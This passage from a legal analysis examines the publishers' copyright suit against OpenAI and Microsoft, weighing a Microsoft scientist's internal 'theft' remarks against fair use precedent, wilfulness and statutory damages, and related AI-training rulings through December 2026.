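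A prediction of harm is weaker evidence than a measurement. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not change how often they visited the publishers' sites. OpenAI also points out that the Times has more subscribers than ever and that more than 95 percent of the Times works in the case predate OpenAI's founding in 2015. The publishers reply that the defendants must prove there was no harm, according to PPC Land. They also have Microsoft's own figures on how rarely Copilot users click through to their sites.

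The Second Circuit's 2015 decision in *Authors Guild v. Google* is a bigger problem for the publishers. Google had scanned millions of books and showed searchers short extracts. The court accepted that some people would find a fact in an extract and not buy the book, but it held that copyright generally doesn't protect an author against that kind of loss, because nobody owns facts. If people stop visiting the Times because Copilot has told them who won an election, the harm to the Times may be real but count for little under the fourth factor. Most of the harm Hecht warned about could be of this kind.

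The publishers have a better precedent in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television news and let subscribers search for and watch clips. The Second Circuit ruled that this wasn't fair use, mainly because TVEyes was offering a service that Fox could have licensed. That fits Hecht's complaint that LLMs have no way to pass money down the supply chain, and Microsoft's own deals with publishers are evidence that a licensing market exists. However, TVEyes subscribers watched Fox's actual broadcasts, whereas Copilot users mostly read new sentences.

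Sag (2026), a law professor, rejects the licensing argument in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. He argues that copyright owners can't claim the market for a transformative use, that companies sometimes buy licences just to get access or avoid a lawsuit, and that licensing on the scale of the internet is impossible. The last point is too strong if it means that publishers shouldn't get paid either. It may be impossible to license every forum post, but it is possible to license articles from five news companies that have lawyers and a price list.

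The documents, including Hecht's words, may be most useful against Microsoft's grounding, in which Copilot fetches articles to answer a question. Grounding uses recent news, so it can replace a visit to a publisher's site in a way that training on a 1941 sports page can't. PPC Land reports that the publishers are seeking judgment on grounding only against Microsoft, because a dispute over sanctions is holding up the same claim against OpenAI.

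His remark about what creators intended might also help the publishers answer another defence. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI argues that the publishers gave it an implied licence to browse their sites until they changed their robots.txt files, and the publishers deny it existed. Someone who never intended a use is unlikely to have agreed to it. But Hecht was apparently writing about training, not browsing, and his words don't count against OpenAI under the employee rule, so the remark can't help the publishers much.

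### Does it matter if Microsoft's staff thought it was wrong?

Steven Lieberman, the publishers' lawyer, says the documents show for the first time that OpenAI and Microsoft understood that what they were doing was wrong, Colliander reports. Michigan Public's *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025) reports that he had already accused the companies in March 2025 of "profiting wildly from stealing" newspapers' content. Some staff clearly had moral doubts, but that is far from proof that the two companies knew they were doing wrong, and further still from proof that they knew it was illegal.

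Even if Lieberman is right, the Supreme Court has given mixed signals about whether bad faith counts against fair use. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), The Nation magazine had used an unauthorised copy of former president Gerald Ford's memoir to print some of the best parts before the book came out. The Court ruled against the magazine and said that fair use presupposes good faith.

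In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had asked for permission to parody "Oh, Pretty Woman", been refused, and released its version anyway. The Supreme Court held that the refusal didn't count against the group, and hinted in a footnote that a defendant's state of mind might not matter much. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Court called that scepticism justifiable but again left the question open. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), the Second Circuit treated bad faith as relevant but far from decisive, and Stein has to follow that decision unless he thinks the Supreme Court has superseded it.

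*Google v. Oracle* also involved an embarrassing internal email. Google's founders had asked for alternatives to the Java programming language, and an engineer, Tim Lindholm, replied that the alternatives were all bad and that Google needed to negotiate a licence. Oracle's lawyers relied heavily on the email, but Google won. The email was arguably worse for Google than Hecht's remarks are for Microsoft, because Lindholm was answering the founders' question about what the company should do.

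A Meta engineer wrote that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't feel right, but Meta still won its fair use ruling in 2025. Internal statements like this one and Hecht's can cause very bad publicity without changing the outcome of a case.

The fair use factors require a judge to examine the defendant's use, which at least helps the publishers in disputes over what each side may search for. Magistrate Judge Wang refused for this reason to make the Times hand over more material on its own use of AI, as SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang* explains. Microsoft's plans for its products are therefore more relevant than the Times's opinion of chatbots, but that doesn't make a Microsoft employee's moral judgement relevant.

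### Wilfulness and damages

A defendant's state of mind matters much more to damages. A copyright owner who registered a work in time can ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The normal range is $750 to $30,000 per work. If the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000.

In the Second Circuit, infringement is wilful if the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the owner's rights. Hecht's remarks could help show that Microsoft was warned, but the publishers would need to prove that the warning reached someone with power over the copying early enough. A document from 2024 can't show that copying in 2020 was wilful, though it could help with later copying. Microsoft will also say that it honestly believed training was fair use. That belief is hard to call reckless, since two federal judges agreed with it in 2025, at least about books.

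A warning about "theft" isn't quite a warning about infringement, because a manager could read Hecht's documents, agree that the practice was unfair to writers, and still accept a lawyer's advice that it was legal. The "mockery" remark is closer to a legal warning, but it came from someone managers wouldn't consult on the law.

The publishers want Stein to rule that damages are counted per article, rather than treating each newspaper issue as one work. The difference is large for the Times alone, whose articles in the case run from 1928 to 2024. At roughly one issue a day, the paper published about 35,000 issues in that time.

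| Way of counting | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,030,928 articles | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| About 35,000 issues | $26 million | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because they assume that the Times wins on every article. OpenAI disputes the ownership or registration of millions of works across the news cases, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Proving wilfulness multiplies the maximum damages by five, while counting articles instead of issues multiplies them by about 170. Microsoft therefore has more reason to worry about whether the court counts articles or issues, and Hecht's documents have no bearing on that question.

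The Second Circuit's precedents on this point concern music. The court has allowed one award for an album that the owner sold only as a whole, and separate awards for songs that the owner also sold individually. By that logic, the publishers have a decent case for separate awards for recent articles, which readers can open one at a time on the web, and a weaker case for a page from 1941.

### Copyright protects writing, not labor

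Hecht's phrase describes something copyright law deliberately doesn't cover. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a rival publisher had copied more than a thousand listings from a telephone company's directory. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the rival because an alphabetical list of names wasn't original, and effort alone doesn't earn a copyright. OpenAI quotes *Feist*'s statement that "the primary objective of copyright is not to reward the labor of authors" on the first page of its motion.

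This doesn't defeat the publishers' claim. A news article's wording is usually original, and the publishers own the copyright in it however long it took to write. But if a chatbot repeats only the facts, *Feist* is a good answer to the argument that developers owe publishers for the work behind a story, such as three months of phone calls.

"Theft" has a similar problem. Prosecutors charged Paul Dowling, who sold bootleg Elvis Presley records by mail, under a federal law against moving stolen property across state lines. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court threw out his convictions under that law, reasoning that someone who infringes a copyright doesn't take physical control of it or wholly deprive the owner of its use. This is essentially the objection that the publisher still has its article.

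*Dowling* doesn't make copying harmless, though lawyers sometimes cite it as if it did. Dowling had still infringed copyright, and the ruling left his other convictions in place. Justice Stephen Breyer later wrote, in a concurring opinion in the *Grokster* file-sharing case, that deliberate unlawful copying is as much a taking of property as ordinary theft. If Stein finds that Microsoft infringed, the legal distinction between infringement and theft won't help the company.

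The closest legal match for Hecht's complaint is misappropriation. During the First World War, the International News Service copied the Associated Press's reports from noticeboards and early editions in the eastern United States, then wired the news to its own customers, who sometimes published it before AP's papers in the west did. AP couldn't own the facts, but in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918) the Supreme Court ruled for AP because INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown". OpenAI cites the case for its statement that facts are free.

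Modern law leaves very little of that claim. Federal copyright law overrides most state claims that amount to complaints about copying. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the Second Circuit kept a narrow exception for "hot news", which applies only when the plaintiff paid to gather time-sensitive information and a direct competitor is free-riding on it. The free-riding must also threaten to reduce the incentive to produce the information so much that its quality or existence is in danger, much like the doom loop.

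The Times and the Daily News group brought claims for unfair competition by misappropriation. Stein dismissed them in March 2025 and explained in an opinion the following month that federal copyright law displaced them. Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) describes how he trimmed the suit but left the main infringement claims in place. He was probably right to dismiss the misappropriation claims, because two-thirds of the Times works in the case appeared before 1981 and were too old to be hot news. The publishers are therefore using Hecht's complaint about labor and economic survival to support a claim about copying text.

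Microsoft compared LLMs to the video recorder to defend against the claim that the companies contributed to infringement by users. Stein also rejected this defence at the pleading stage in April 2025, partly because the companies had an ongoing relationship with their users and had allegedly built the products from the publishers' works, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025).

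### What other judges have decided about AI training

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI developers within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the use of books to train an LLM "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes", a line OpenAI quotes. He also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated books. Anthropic then settled, so no appeals court reviewed his decision on training.

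In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same result much more reluctantly. He thought training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in most cases, because a model could flood the market with competing works and leave people with less reason to write. This theory is called market dilution. According to a summary of the ruling by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, Meta won because the authors had produced too little evidence of it.

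The two judges disagreed about whether training is comparable to education. Alsup likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce competing books. Chhabria replied that a schoolchild can't produce countless competing books in almost no time. Chhabria's argument, which is similar to Goetze's point about speed and scale, is stronger.

The publishers have tried to supply the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles through OpenAI's paid service would cost about $6,800, and they say that a company, Prism News, runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees, according to PPC Land. They also quote Chhabria's suggestion that news may be more vulnerable to this competition than other writing. Sag argues that such harm is speculative and collective, and that an individual copyright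 is a poor tool against it. Hecht's published remarks don't seem to mention mass-produced, cheap articles, so they add little to the dilution theory.

The only appeals court to rule on AI training has sided with a copyright owner. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of points in judges' opinions. A start-up, Ross Intelligence, trained a rival search tool on about 25,000 memos, and many of the memos' questions came from those headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying wasn't fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate decision on the question.

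The opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* is somewhat encouraging for anyone relying on internal documents, because the court relied on the fact that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's executives hoped it would serve as a substitute for Westlaw, that its advertisements compared the two, and that some law firms switched. Turley's memos are a closer parallel than Hecht's documents, since Turley predicted what his own product would do to publishers. Hecht was warning about replacing suppliers, not hoping for it, but a judge could use either a warning or a hope as evidence that the company foresaw the harm.

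The ruling is less helpful on the technology. Ross's tool answered legal questions with passages from court opinions and wrote nothing new, and Ross sold it to the same lawyers who used Westlaw. ChatGPT generates text and does much besides summarising news. OpenAI says that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are better guides, while the Times says they don't apply because the plaintiffs there hadn't shown that the models' output competed with their work, as Axios explains. ChatGPT competes with the publishers more directly than the models in those cases competed with the novelists, but much less directly than Ross competed with Thomson Reuters.

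Lobby groups have read the decision in opposite ways. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, titled his piece *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), considers the decision a disservice to fair use. None of these decisions binds Stein, who has to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit.

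### The case in December 2026

Stein does not seem to have ruled on the summary judgment motions by early December 2026. The two sides filed oppositions to each other's motions on 23 October, and both defendants have asked for oral argument. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reports that, as of late November, the court had not yet scheduled a hearing in the related case brought by book authors, where the written arguments were complete.

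*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and the film-maker Ken Burns joined briefs for the plaintiffs, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association supported the companies. The Justice Department had argued in September that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers.

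The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It told the court that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't, Rijo reports. Its view of training is striking because Wikipedia is the best example in Hecht's research of unpaid work that improves a technology company's product.

The publishers have also had setbacks. Stein dismissed further claims in the Times and Ziff Davis cases on 6 August, and in October the plaintiffs withdrew a study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without saying so, according to OpenAI's page on the lawsuit. Without the study, the companies' internal documents matter a little more to the plaintiffs.

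Stein could compromise, much as Wikimedia suggests, by accepting the training and sending the grounding claims to a jury. A trial could take place in 2027. Jurors would see Hecht's documents and perhaps hear from Hecht himself, and they may care more than a judge would that a Microsoft scientist used the word "theft". That risk gives Microsoft a reason to settle, although Anthropic's example suggests that the size of the possible damages would be a much bigger reason.
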